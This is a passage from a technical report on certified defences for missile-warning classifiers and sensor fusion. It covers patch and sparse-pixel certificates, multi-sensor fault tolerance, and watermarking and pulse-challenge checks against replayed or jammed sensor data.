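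*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies this set by covering parts of the image with blank masks. For a patch of 2 by 2 pixels on a 6 by 6 grid, nine masks of 3 by 3 pixels are enough. Each mask covers rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6 and columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, so every possible patch fits completely under at least one mask.

Suppose the grid shows empty sky, and an attacker alters the four pixels in rows 3–4 and columns 3–4. Only the central mask, which covers rows 3–5 and columns 3–5, hides all four pixels.

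1. In the first round, the software makes nine copies of the grid, each with one mask, and classifies them. The copy with the central mask gets the label "no launch". The attacker may be able to make the other eight say "launch".
2. The labels disagree, so the software takes the copy in the minority and adds each of the nine masks in turn. The patch is already hidden, so all nine results are "no launch", and the software returns that label.
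3. The attacker might instead try to win with a false minority, for example by making one of the eight copies say "aurora". The second round exposes this, because adding the central mask to that copy hides the patch and changes its label to "no launch". The software discards "aurora" for failing to get the same label nine times.

The proof requires the classifier to label the original grid correctly under every pair of masks. Engineers can check this on a labelled test image, and if it holds, the defended classifier returns the correct label whatever the attacker puts in the patch.

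If the four altered pixels are instead a real plume, the data are the same as before, so the software hides the plume and again returns "no launch". The indistinguishability argument therefore applies to patches too. A patch certificate for an empty frame guarantees that the classifier will also return "no launch" for any launch small enough to fit inside the patch. The method suits images in which the evidence covers much more area than the patch.

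A sequence of frames might provide that evidence. If a plume crosses the whole 64-pixel frame at a steady speed, a fixed mask 16 pixels wide hides it for roughly a quarter of the sequence, and two masks hide it for at most about half. This is only a possible design. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists video as a direction for future work on patch certificates.

### Patch results since PatchCleanser

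On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9 per cent, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended classifier. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent for a patch covering about 8 per cent of the image and to 20.5 per cent for one covering a quarter. Two patches are harder to defend against than one of the same total area. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2 per cent for one 2 per cent patch and 45.8 per cent for two 1 per cent patches.

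Lyu and colleagues report 75.5 per cent for a single 2 per cent patch. They use one round of masks that hides every possible patch in six copies, so at least six votes are free of the attacker's influence. Their main theorems prove this coverage, but coverage alone doesn't guarantee a correct result. When labels disagree, the rule selects a label with exactly six votes or, if there is none, the most common label. An attacker could make a seventh copy give the correct label, and the rule would then take the most common label, which might be wrong. Unless a further condition rules this out, the 75.5 per cent is weaker evidence than PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent.

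Good results on ImageNet don't necessarily carry over to other images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to photographs of road signs and could certify only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent of them with two ordinary classifiers. Training the classifiers on masked images raised this to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The study used 2,000 test images, trained each classifier once and added all its patches digitally. Adapting the method to infrared frames will probably require retraining the classifier and measuring it again.

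Other variants certify a different kind of output. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels at once, which would be useful for a frame showing several events. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies that the software will raise an alarm if a patch changes the label, but does not recover the original label. For patches covering about 2 per cent of the image, it certified almost all the images that its classifier labelled correctly. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can make such a system raise alarms continually. This would disable a driverless car, but in missile warning an alarm about possible interference is useful because crews can turn to another sensor.

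### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

Xiang and colleagues check their condition on clean, labelled test images and don't aim to guarantee the label of an individual image in use. By contrast, a warning officer has a single live image, which someone may already have altered and whose true label is unknown.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that running the same check on the live image can't produce a certificate if a patch has changed the ordinary classifier's label and the original image would have passed the check. The check requires every pair of masks to leave the live image's label unchanged, but the mask that hides the patch brings back the original label.

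MRCert uses up to four masks instead of two. It certifies an altered image if some first mask gives a label that stays the same no matter which three masks are added. The first mask can remove the existing patch. The others account for a possible second difference from the original image, since the location of the attacker's change is unknown.

In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs attacked with patches 16 pixels wide (about 0.5 per cent of the image), MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1 per cent of those whose ordinary label the attack had changed. The figure fell to 24.8 per cent for patches 32 pixels wide (about 2 per cent). PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none at either size. On unaltered photographs, MRCert's certified accuracy for the larger patch was 39.5 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for PatchCURE.

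Zhou and colleagues took 34 hours to certify all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That is within the five-second limit in the Pentagon's 2026 notice, though missile-warning images could be much larger.

The guarantee applies only if the live image is clean or contains a single patch no larger than the certified size. It protects the label the classifier would have given the clean image, and that label may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such errors to obtain a certificate for an incorrect label.

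### A limited number of changed pixels

Sparse certificates cover every image within a given L0 distance of the original, which limits how many pixels can change but doesn't require the changed pixels to be adjacent. These changes could describe stuck pixels or stray particle hits on an infrared detector.

Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, published in 2020, certifies this set by showing the classifier only a random selection of pixels and repeating the vote many times. If an attacker changes m of the d pixels and each copy reveals k of them, the chance that a copy reveals none of the changed pixels is

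C(d − m, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Only copies that reveal a changed pixel can switch their vote.

Suppose each copy reveals 100 of the 4,096 pixels in the invented frame and 99 per cent of the copies are classified as "no launch". Changing 27 pixels affects at most 49 per cent of the copies, so "no launch" keeps just over half the votes. Changing 28 could remove that majority, so the certificate covers changes to up to 27 pixels. But the bright plume has only nine pixels, and about 80 per cent of the copies would reveal none of them, so the certified classifier would miss the plume.

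Engineers can also certify robustness to sparse changes in features other than pixels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studied networks that first describe an image with yes-or-no features, then derive the label from those features. It certified how many features could flip without changing the label. Raising the rate of random flips could increase that number but lower accuracy. In missile warning, the features might be "moving" or "brightening", but a certificate covering two wrong features wouldn't measure how much interference it takes to cause those errors.

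Fractional norms are intermediate between counting changed pixels and adding up the sizes of the changes. For a power p between 0 and 1, the set contains every image x′ with

Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|^p ≤ ε.

When p is one half, changing one pixel by 0.9 measures 0.95, while changing nine pixels by 0.1 each measures 2.8, although the total change is the same. A limit on this measure therefore allows a larger total change when it is concentrated in a few pixels than when it is spread over many. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, Levine (2022) built classifiers with a known limit on how quickly their scores change under this measure. The certificates have no sampling error for digital images, and the method works at ImageNet scale.

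Levine also allows measures in which each further change to the same pixel adds less to the total. One such measure might stop counting once a pixel has changed by, say, 0.2, so a pixel stuck at full brightness would use up no more of the limit than one that is off by 0.2. Applying this to infrared detectors is an inference, and a limit that allows nine faulty pixels would still allow a nine-pixel plume to be erased.

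### Light that moves to nearby pixels

Vibration, poor focus or a turbulent atmosphere can move light from one pixel to its neighbours. Lp norms are a poor measure of this movement. Moving the invented plume sideways by one pixel is an L2 change of 2.2, while moving it by either 3 or 30 pixels is a change of 3.8, because the old and new positions no longer overlap.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much light has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. In its basic form, it multiplies each amount of light by the distance it moves and takes the smallest possible total. The plume contains 8.1 units of light above the background, so moving it one pixel gives a distance of 8.1 and moving it 30 pixels gives 243. The certified set is {x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε}, where W is this distance, usually computed after scaling both images to the same total brightness. This set doesn't describe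 dazzling well because dazzling adds light.

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) claims the first certified defence designed for the Wasserstein distance. The method represents a change to an image as flows of light between pixels and adds random noise to the flows. An existing L1 certificate for the flows then gives a Wasserstein certificate for the image.

Radar and brightness measurements are often time series (values recorded one after another), and the method has worked less well on these. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) found that smoothing recovered some accuracy against very small changes, but not at a distance of about 0.06. It concluded that the approach had limited success, both in the share of series it certified and in accuracy under attack. These early results give little reason to choose a Wasserstein certificate for missile warning unless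 someone has improved on them for the sensor in question.

### Sets learned from recordings

Some input changes have no convenient formula. For example, how laser light scatters inside a telescope depends on the telescope's lenses and coatings and the angle of the beam. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter proposed learning the set of possible changes from pairs of recordings, one clean and one altered.

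They used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. One compresses the difference between the recordings into a short list of numbers, z. The other, g, takes the clean image and z and reconstructs the altered image. The certified set is

{g(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε},

so an attacker may choose any z of limited length. Engineers can apply random noise to z instead of the pixels and use the familiar radius formula. Wong and Kolter used learned sets for robustness to common image corruptions and changes in lighting.

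Such a certificate is mathematically sound for everything g can produce, but its relevance to a real attack depends on the recordings. If engineers recorded one laser at five angles, the learned set might include realistic angles in between, but the proof does not guarantee that it includes a second laser or a stronger one. Wong and Kolter define measures of how well a set fits the recorded changes. A buyer could ask to see these measures for recordings the engineers kept out of training. Even a good score would only show that the set fits changes like those already collected, and an adversary could use a different kind.

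### One physical change measured by two sensors

The sets so far describe a single input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certified systems that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the car in front turns, both measurements change together. The set is therefore

{(T₁(x, z), T₂(p, z)) : z in S},

where x is the camera image, p is the lidar data, and one number z, such as the car's angle, determines both changes.

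The proof divides the range of angles into small steps, as TSS does for rotation, and adds separate noise to each sensor's data. Instead of a vote, the system takes the median of its confidence scores over many noisy copies. If two neighbouring angles differ by at most M₁ in the camera image and M₂ in the lidar data, and the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂, the median can fall no lower than the percentile

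Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)).

In an invented example where both M values are 0.05 and both noise levels are 0.25, this is the 39th percentile. The system is certified to detect the car if the 39th-percentile score is above the detection threshold at every sampled angle.

Huang and colleagues assume that, within a sufficiently small step between angles, the change is never larger than it is at either end of the step. They checked this by experiment but did not prove it, so their certificate depends on the assumption. TSS calculates a strict bound on the corresponding error for rotated images.

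Huang and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, with 62 scenes for turning and 62 for changes in distance. For turns of up to 30 degrees, one system combining camera and lidar had certified detection in every scene, compared with 76 per cent of scenes for a camera alone and none for lidar alone. When the car's distance varied between 10 and 15 metres, that system's certified detection rate fell to zero, while the camera alone reached 27 per cent and a second combined system reached 61 per cent. Adding a sensor can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the software combines the data.

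The missile-warning equivalent would be an infrared sensor and a radar observing the same missile from a changing angle. COMMIT's set would suit that natural variation, but it includes only changes that the same physical motion produces in both measurements, so it excludes the effect of a jammer on the radar alone. Later work on mixed inputs includes MMCert, for models that take several types of data, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026).

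### Matching the sets to sensor deceptions

Partial dazzling resembles a patch combined with a gain change. The laser saturates one area, while scattered light or an automatic adjustment changes the brightness of the rest. An engineer might write the set as

{r ⊙ (e^k × (x + b)) + (1 − r) ⊙ x′},

with limits on the size of the patch and on k and b. PatchCleanser certifies the patch and TSS certifies the brightness change, but neither certifies both at once. A combined proof seems possible. It would need the classifier to tolerate every permitted brightness change under every pair of masks.

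The patch model matches laser dazzling only while the saturated area fits inside the certified patch. In the 64 by 64 frame, a patch of 2 per cent is a square of about 9 by 9 pixels. Under the simplifying assumption that the laser's light weakens with the square of the distance from the centre of the spot, the saturated area grows in proportion to the laser's power. A laser that just fills the patch would then saturate about 20 per cent of the frame at ten times the power. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on photographs had fallen to 20.5 per cent when the patch covered a quarter of the image. If the laser saturates the whole frame, no unaffected pixels remain on which to base a certificate.

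Narrowband jamming is confined to a limited range of radio frequencies. If w₁ to wₘ are the waves within that range, the set is

{x + c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ},

where the strengths c₁ to cₘ can have any value. This is a subspace, a set that is unlimited in some directions and has no width in the others. If engineers know the jammed range, they can filter it out before classification, and the label then stays the same however strong the jamming is.

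When the range is unknown, double masking might work on frequencies instead of pixels. If the radar's frequencies are divided into six bands and the jammer occupies two neighbouring ones, masks over bands 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 cover every possible pair, as they did for the rows of the grid. The classifier would have to recognise an echo after losing the bands under any two masks, but masks 1–3 and 4–6 together remove all six bands, so no echo could pass the test. Engineers would need more and narrower bands, or a jammer that occupies a smaller share of them.

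The same difficulty affects the 6 by 6 grid. Four of its nine masks cover the corners, and any two of them still leave at least half the grid visible, so the test is demanding but possible. The choice of masks matters more on a single line of frequencies.

A frequency certificate also requires the receiver to remain linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. Strong jamming can overload the electronics and create disturbances outside the jammed frequencies. Even in a perfect receiver, a strong tone spreads into neighbouring bands when the recording is short. The certificate does not cover noise across the radar's whole frequency range, or copied pulses with the same frequencies as the echo.

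Decoys and replays don't fit any of these sets unless engineers include something the attacker cannot copy. For example, a radar might change the pattern of each pulse unpredictably. The set of replays would then contain only signals with earlier patterns, and engineers could try to prove that the classifier rejects all of them. The proof would depend on how closely an old pattern can match the new one. For random patterns of 100 positive or negative steps, the typical match is about 10 per cent of a perfect one. An attacker could compensate by transmitting more power, so the test would have to compare the signals' shape and ignore their strength.

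A device that receives the new pulse and retransmits it immediately has the correct pattern, so this set excludes old recordings but not fresh copies. In a data link, a signed time or serial number similarly excludes replayed messages, and the receiver checks it cryptographically. A decoy has to be distinguished by a physical difference, such as how quickly air slows it. The attacker can still choose the decoy's weight and shape, so a limit on this difference would rest on an estimate of what the attacker can build.

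None of these studies tested a missile-warning sensor. In the table, "inferred" means that the match between a sensor effect and a set comes from the reasoning above and not from any cited study.

| Effect on the sensor | Candidate set | What must be bounded | Who controls it | Published certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gain or brightness change | Brightness and contrast | Size of the change, with no saturation | Sensor's makers for drift, attacker for stray light | Yes, for photographs |
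| Poor focus | Gaussian blur | Width of the blur | Sensor's makers and the environment | Yes, for photographs |
| Scattered faulty pixels (inferred) | L0 or fractional norm | Number of pixels, or total cost | Sensor's makers and the environment | Yes, for general images |
| Vibration or shimmer (inferred) | Wasserstein ball | Amount of light moved and distance | Satellite's makers and the environment | Yes, with limited success on time series |
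| Partial dazzling (inferred) | Patch plus gain change | Saturated area and gain change | Mainly the attacker, through laser power | Yes for each part, not for both together in the studies cited |
| Scattered laser light of a recorded type (inferred) | Learned set | Length of z, and how well the recordings represent the attack | Engineers choose the recordings, attacker chooses the laser | Yes, for lighting changes and image corruptions |
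| Narrowband jamming (inferred) | Subspace of frequencies | Width of the jammed range, with a linear receiver | Attacker | Not in the studies cited |
| Missile seen from a new angle by two sensors (inferred) | Shared motion parameter | Change in angle or distance | The missile's motion | Yes, for camera and lidar in simulation |
| Decoy (inferred) | Imitations that differ in a physical property | Smallest difference the attacker can achieve | Attacker, within the laws of physics | Not in the studies cited |
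| Replay of an old radar signal (inferred) | Signals with earlier pulse patterns | Match between old and new patterns | Defender, by varying the pulses | Not in the studies cited |

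## Guarantees when some sensors are deceived

The certified sets described so far assume limits on how an attacker can change the data, and jamming, dazzling and decoys often exceed those limits. Engineers can instead assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker deceives and allow false readings of any size. If a system has n sensors and the attacker deceives at most q, the set contains every combination of readings in which at least n − q sensors report what they would have reported without the attack. This set is an L0 ball of radius q, measured in sensors instead of pixels.

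Radar jamming 20 dB stronger than the echo was 172 times the certified radius in the earlier example, but here it counts as one deceived sensor. So does a replayed recording. (COMMIT, the method for a camera and lidar, covers a different case, because it assumes that both sensors measure the same real change.)

Suppose three satellites view the same launch site, a separate classifier labels the data from each, and the attacker can deceive only one satellite. If all three labels are "launch", at least two of them come from genuine data. If the vote is two to one, at least one of the two matching labels comes from genuine data. The majority is reliable only if the classifiers label genuine data correctly, so ordinary mistakes also count towards q. If one satellite is dazzled and the classifier for another misreads a patch of glare, two of the three votes are wrong.

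### Combining ranges from several sensors

Sensors that measure a time or a position rarely agree exactly, even when they all work. In Marzullo (1990), *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, each sensor therefore reports a range. A working sensor's range contains the true value, so the ranges of any two working sensors overlap. The software finds every value that lies in at least n − q of the ranges and returns the shortest interval containing all those values.

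In an invented example, three satellites estimate when a rocket engine ignited, in seconds after a reference time. Satellite A reports 10–14 and satellite B reports 12–16. An attacker controls what satellite C reports. Since q is 1, a value must lie in at least two of the three ranges.

| Range from C | Combined result | What the crew can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 12–14 | C is wrong |
| 15–19 | 12–16 | Either A or C is wrong |
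| 0–100 | 10–16 | Nothing looks wrong |

The crew can identify C in the top row because its range overlaps neither of the others. *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) gives the general rule that a sensor is faulty if it belongs to no group of n − q sensors whose ranges all share a value. A more careful attacker chooses a range that overlaps only one of the two working sensors' ranges, as in the middle row.

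The result contains the true time in every row. It never extends beyond 10–16, the span of the two working satellites, because any value in two of the three ranges lies in at least one working satellite's range. With only A and C, either of which may be deceived, a value needs to lie in only one range to be included. If C reports 30–34, the result is 10–34, and a more extreme report from C would widen it further.

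In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that Marzullo's result always contains the true value. But the result can jump when a reading barely changes. If C moves from 16–20 to 16.1–20.1, it no longer overlaps B, and the result shrinks from 12–16 to 12–14. Rushby generally prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier that has a Lipschitz bound, so small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the result. For q = 1, the variant takes the second-highest lower limit and the second-lowest upper limit, which gives 12–16 in both cases.

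### Estimating motion with deceived sensors

Warning crews also need to know a missile's path, which software estimates from many sensor readings over time. A moving object's state is the list of numbers that describes its motion, such as position and speed. A system is observable if its sensors' readings determine the state.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied systems of the form

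x(t+1) = F x(t), y(t) = H x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, F describes how it changes from one moment to the next, H describes what the sensors measure, and y is the list of readings. The attack, e, is zero for every working sensor and can be any number for a deceived one. Control engineers usually assume that disturbances have a maximum size or follow known statistics. Fawzi and colleagues assume neither, because an attacker need not respect such limits. They do assume that the attacker deceives at most q sensors and that the set of deceived sensors does not change.

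Their condition for correcting the attack is that any two different states must produce different readings at more than 2q sensors. Suppose the attacker can alter one sensor (q = 1) and two states differ in the readings of only two sensors. If the object is in the first state, the attacker can change the first sensor's reading to match the second state. If the object is in the second state, the attacker can change the second sensor's reading to match the first state. Both attacks produce the same data, so no software can determine which state the object is in.

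*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) expresses the condition in terms of removing sensors. Software can correct q deceived sensors if the system remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Detecting that something is wrong only requires the system to remain observable after any q sensors are removed. When each sensor can determine the state alone, these conditions give the following limits.

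| Sensors | Deceived sensors the software can detect | Deceived sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

With two sensors, one false reading produces a disagreement, but the readings don't show which sensor to believe. With three, the two genuine readings outvote the false one. But a crew can't rely on the figures in the last two columns at the same time. A crew that discards the odd reading out of three assumes that the attacker deceived only one sensor. If two sensors give matching false readings, the crew will discard the genuine one.

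Correction always fails when an attacker deceives half the sensors or more. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) and *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) both derive this limit. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can correct for any smaller number of deceived sensors, but "almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, so a particular set of sensors may be an exception.

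Suppose two sensors measure an object's position and a third measures only its speed. Removing both position sensors leaves no way to find the position, so this set of sensors can't correct for even one deceived sensor. If the attacker shifts one position reading by a constant 50 km, both position readings are consistent with the measured speed but not with each other. Observing for longer doesn't help, because the false track moves exactly like the real one.

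### The effect of noise

Sensors are noisy, so their readings normally disagree slightly. Lee and colleagues show that software can't distinguish a small enough attack from noise, but that an undetected attack can do only limited damage. Suppose two sensors each measure position along a line to within 1 km, and the software averages their readings. Under Lee and colleagues' general test, the alarm sounds when the readings differ by more than about 2.8 km. If the attacker deceives one sensor and the alarm stays off, the average is at most about 2.4 km from the true position.

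*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) covers Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. The software estimates the state separately from each group of n − q sensors and checks whether the group's readings fit that estimate over a period of time. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them attacked, only one of the ten groups of three passed the check, and it was the group of three unattacked sensors.

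The guarantee requires a long enough observation period, which could be a problem when crews have only minutes. It also requires the set of deceived sensors to stay fixed. An adversary who dazzles a satellite for one minute and jams a radar the next has deceived two sensors, even though only one was giving false readings at any moment.

A missile's flight isn't linear either. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same 2q condition for one class of nonlinear systems, and Mishra and colleagues extend their argument to any nonlinear system without noise. The estimator still needs a model of how the object moves. This requirement is reasonable for a warhead coasting through space, but less so for a rocket whose thrust and steering are unknown.

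### Infrared and radar as two sensors

Dual phenomenology, which seeks confirmation from infrared and radar, is the two-sensor case in the table above. If each sensor type can establish alone that a missile is flying, and an adversary deceives only one type, the crew will see that the two disagree but can't tell from the disagreement alone which was deceived. An infrared launch report with no radar detection could mean a hot decoy and a working radar, or a real missile hidden from a deceived radar.

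The crew therefore needs a rule for disagreements, and each simple rule protects against only one kind of error. If an alert requires both sensor types to agree, as in the American practice that Saltini and colleagues describe, an adversary who deceives one type can block a genuine alert but can't cause a false one. If either type is enough for an alert, deceiving one can cause a false alert but can't block a genuine one.

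Some deceptions are obvious. When a receiver is full of noise or a frame's pixels are saturated, the crew knows which sensor to distrust and can fall back on the other one. In coding theory, the mathematics of correcting errors in messages, this is an erasure. Correcting an erasure takes one redundant sensor, whereas correcting an unidentified error takes two. With infrared and radar, a crew that knows the radar is jammed can still use the infrared report but cannot check it against another sensor. Decoys, replays and false echoes are harder to handle because the affected sensor appears to work normally.

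A third independent sensor type would let the crew outvote one deceived type. American satellites carry detectors for nuclear explosions, which Hayes describes as a separate way to confirm that someone has used a nuclear weapon. But those detectors respond only after a weapon has exploded, so they can't help decide whether an incoming missile is real.

Overlapping infrared satellites help against attacks that reach one satellite at a time. If a laser dazzles one of three satellites with a view of the same area, the other two can outvote it. In 2011 STRATCOM rated the theatre warning system's coverage of an area green only if two satellites could view all of it. According to the table, two satellites are enough to detect that one of them is deceived, but not to identify which one.

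A second viewing angle also adds information. Sunlight reflects off a cloud in particular directions, so a glint that reaches one satellite may miss another. The lines of sight from two satellites to a heat source cross at the source's position, which shows whether it is climbing or staying on the ground. This test would rule out a stationary fire, but a rising heat source would pass it and send the same misleading light to every satellite with a view of it.

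### One adversary against both sensor types

The fault count requires only that the attacker deceive no more than q sensors, whether or not the sensors fail independently. Independent physics makes that more likely only for some causes. Suppose that natural causes fool infrared once in 1,000 observations and radar once in 1,000. If those causes are unrelated, they fool both at once in one observation in a million. An adversary who plans an attack on both types creates a common cause. If each half of the attack works half the time, independently of the other, the adversary deceives both types in one attempt out of four.

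Researchers often exclude this problem by assumption. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024), a defence for drones and rovers, covers only attacks on one sensor at a time, because interfering with several sensors on a moving vehicle is difficult. The paper also rejects redundant sensors as a sufficient defence, since physical attacks can compromise those too. The argument from difficulty is weaker for missile warning, because ground radars don't move, geosynchronous satellites stay in nearly the same part of the sky, and the adversary may be a state with years to prepare.

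The number of sensors that one attack can reach is the number to compare with q. The table makes this comparison for several cases in which three infrared satellites and one radar have the object in view. The entries follow from the reasoning above, not from tests of warning systems.

| Deception | Sensors it reaches | What the remaining evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Laser aimed at one satellite | One satellite | The other two satellites outvote it |
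| False echoes at the radar | Radar | Infrared and radar disagree |
| Heat source that imitates a plume | All three satellites | Infrared and radar disagree |
| Intruder in the infrared ground station | All three satellites | Infrared and radar disagree |
| Lasers and radar jamming together | Up to all four sensors | No guarantee if the attack reaches them all |
| Intruder in software that handles infrared and radar | All four sensors | No guarantee |
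| Research rocket mistaken for a weapon | None | All sensors agree on a real launch |

Fawzi and colleagues note that their model treats a corrupted communication link like a corrupted sensor. By the same logic, a computer that processes data from three satellites counts as three corrupted sensors if an intruder controls it. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, two fixed ground sites could process the infrared data at the same time, one as prime and the other as backup. Comparing their outputs could expose an intruder at one site, but with only two sites it couldn't show which was right. The comparison also wouldn't reveal dazzling, because both sites would process the same dazzled image in the same way.

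The plan for FORGE to take in ground radar data makes this more important, because an intruder in the shared software could fake both a satellite warning and the radar report that confirms it. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker doesn't control the program that compares the reports. Sending at least one radar report to the crew by a separate path would preserve the two-sensor count.

The required number of sensors also depends on whether a corrupted source can send different readings to different recipients. *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, which looks for the values on which the most sensor ranges agree and tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the sensors. It therefore needs four sensors, rather than three, to tolerate one that is deceived. This stricter limit suits networks where recipients can be sent different readings.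 In 2011, Army units in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could receive data from some warning satellites without going through the main ground station. A laser in the telescope's view would give all the units the same false picture, but an intruder in the links could send each unit a different false picture.

### The minutes before radar contact

A radar can't confirm a launch that is still below its horizon. For an object at height h above an Earth of radius R, the greatest angle between the radar and the point beneath the object, measured at the Earth's centre, satisfies

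cos θ = R/(R + h).

At a height of 1,000 km the angle is about 30 degrees, which corresponds to some 3,360 km along the ground. Suppose a missile takes off 6,000 km from the radar, flies towards it and covers ground at 5.6 km per second, roughly 10,000 km in half an hour. If it has reached a height of 1,000 km by the time it comes within view, the radar's first chance to detect it comes about eight minutes after launch. (This simple calculation ignores the slower start and the bending of radar waves in the atmosphere.)

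During those eight minutes, only one type of sensor is available. Three satellites can still outvote one dazzled satellite, but the system can't detect a deception that reaches all of them. The lack of a radar detection at this stage is a missing reading, and software that counted it as a vote for "no launch" would create a false disagreement.

How long this gap lasts in practice is not public. STRATCOM removed its ten measures of warning performance from the released instruction. Hayes lists the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology as one of the criteria these measures relate to, but gives no figure.

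Radar coverage may also be missing for part of a threat area. If infrared and radar each cover 75 per cent of the area, the minimum for a green rating, the area covered by both could be as small as 50 per cent. The officer therefore can't tell from two green ratings whether both types can observe a particular launch, and needs to know the coverage at that place and time.

### Detecting a replay with a watermark

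Checking whether a track obeys the laws of motion doesn't detect a replayed recording of a real missile, because the real missile obeyed them. If an adversary replays matching recordings to every sensor, the readings will also agree. Defences against replay therefore need to establish that the data are new.

Physical watermarking adds a small random signal to a system and checks that the sensors respond to it. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this for industrial control in 2009, in *Secure Control against Replay Attacks*. An intruder might replay old, normal readings from a machine to its operators while damaging it. The defence works as follows:

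1. The controller adds a small random amount to each command and keeps a record of these additions.
2. The machine responds to them, so live readings contain a faint trace of the same random pattern.
3. The software compares the readings with the record. Live readings match the current pattern, whereas a recording contains the trace of an old one.

A weak watermark takes more readings to detect. If its effect on each reading is a tenth the size of the noise, correlating N readings with the watermark makes it stand out from the noise by √N/10 standard deviations, so reaching 3 standard deviations takes 900 readings. A stronger watermark takes fewer readings to detect but disturbs the machine more.

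A warning centre can't add random commands to a foreign missile, so the method can't authenticate the missile's motion. It could authenticate part of the data's path from the satellite to the ground. In a hypothetical design, the satellite shifts its telescope slightly left or right before each frame, in a random sequence that ground staff keep secret. Over 20 frames, an old recording has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching the sequence.

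This would expose a recording that someone inserted after the telescope. An intruder who knew the shifts could edit the recording to match, so the order of the shifts must stay secret until the data arrive. The method would not expose false light entering the telescope, because the shifts would move that light across the image just as they move a real plume.

### Challenging the scene with a radar pulse

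An active sensor sends out energy and measures what comes back, so it can vary its transmission unpredictably and check the response. PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this by switching off the sensor's transmission at random moments. The receiver should then detect only background noise, so a signal that continues is coming from another transmitter.

A radar could skip pulses in the same way, but it would have to wait for earlier echoes to fade, which takes 20 milliseconds for targets up to 3,000 km away. The silence would then expose a noise jammer or a recording that plays continuously, but not a repeater that transmits only when it receives a pulse.

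Changing the pattern of each pulse unpredictably prevents even a repeater from appearing closer than it is. The idea comes from distance bounding, which Brands and Chaum described in 1993 as a way to check that a device is nearby. The checking device sends an unpredictable challenge and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a response that arrives after time t comes from no farther than c × t/2. The other device can appear farther away by delaying its response, but it can't respond before the challenge arrives.

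For a radar, the pulse is the question and the echo is the answer. A repeater that waits 1 microsecond adds 150 metres to its apparent range, but it can't make itself appear closer. This limit rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker can't predict the pulse pattern or learn it from inside the radar.
- The radar checks each echo against the latest pattern and rejects a strong signal with the wrong shape.
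- The radar's clock is accurate, and it matches each echo to the right pulse.
- The pattern changes quickly. If each step lasts 1 microsecond, a device that recognises a step early and answers strongly might gain up to about 150 metres.

The check proves only that something within the measured range reflected or retransmitted the new pulse. A repeater much closer to the radar could have produced the delay, so there may be no missile at that range.

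A second radar in a different place can test whether a repeater has added false range to a target. Each radar receives the repeater's signal from the direction of the repeater and places the false target farther along that line. The two lines cross only at the repeater, so any added delay makes the radars measure different positions for the target. If the lines meet at a right angle and each radar measures 15 km of extra range, the two positions are about 21 km apart. The difference is detectable only if it exceeds the radars' measurement errors. Two coordinated repeaters could also deceive both radars, so the guarantee still depends on how many sensors the adversary can reach.

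### Passive sensors and signed data

A passive infrared sensor sends out no signal like a radar pulse. It receives light that the plume emits regardless of what the satellite does, so it cannot check that light for a response to a challenge. Changing a filter or moving the telescope tests the sensor's own equipment, but any source that emits the right light will pass the test. A satellite could send a challenge by firing a laser and timing the reflection, but it would then be an active sensor and would have to detect a faint reflection from 36,000 km away.

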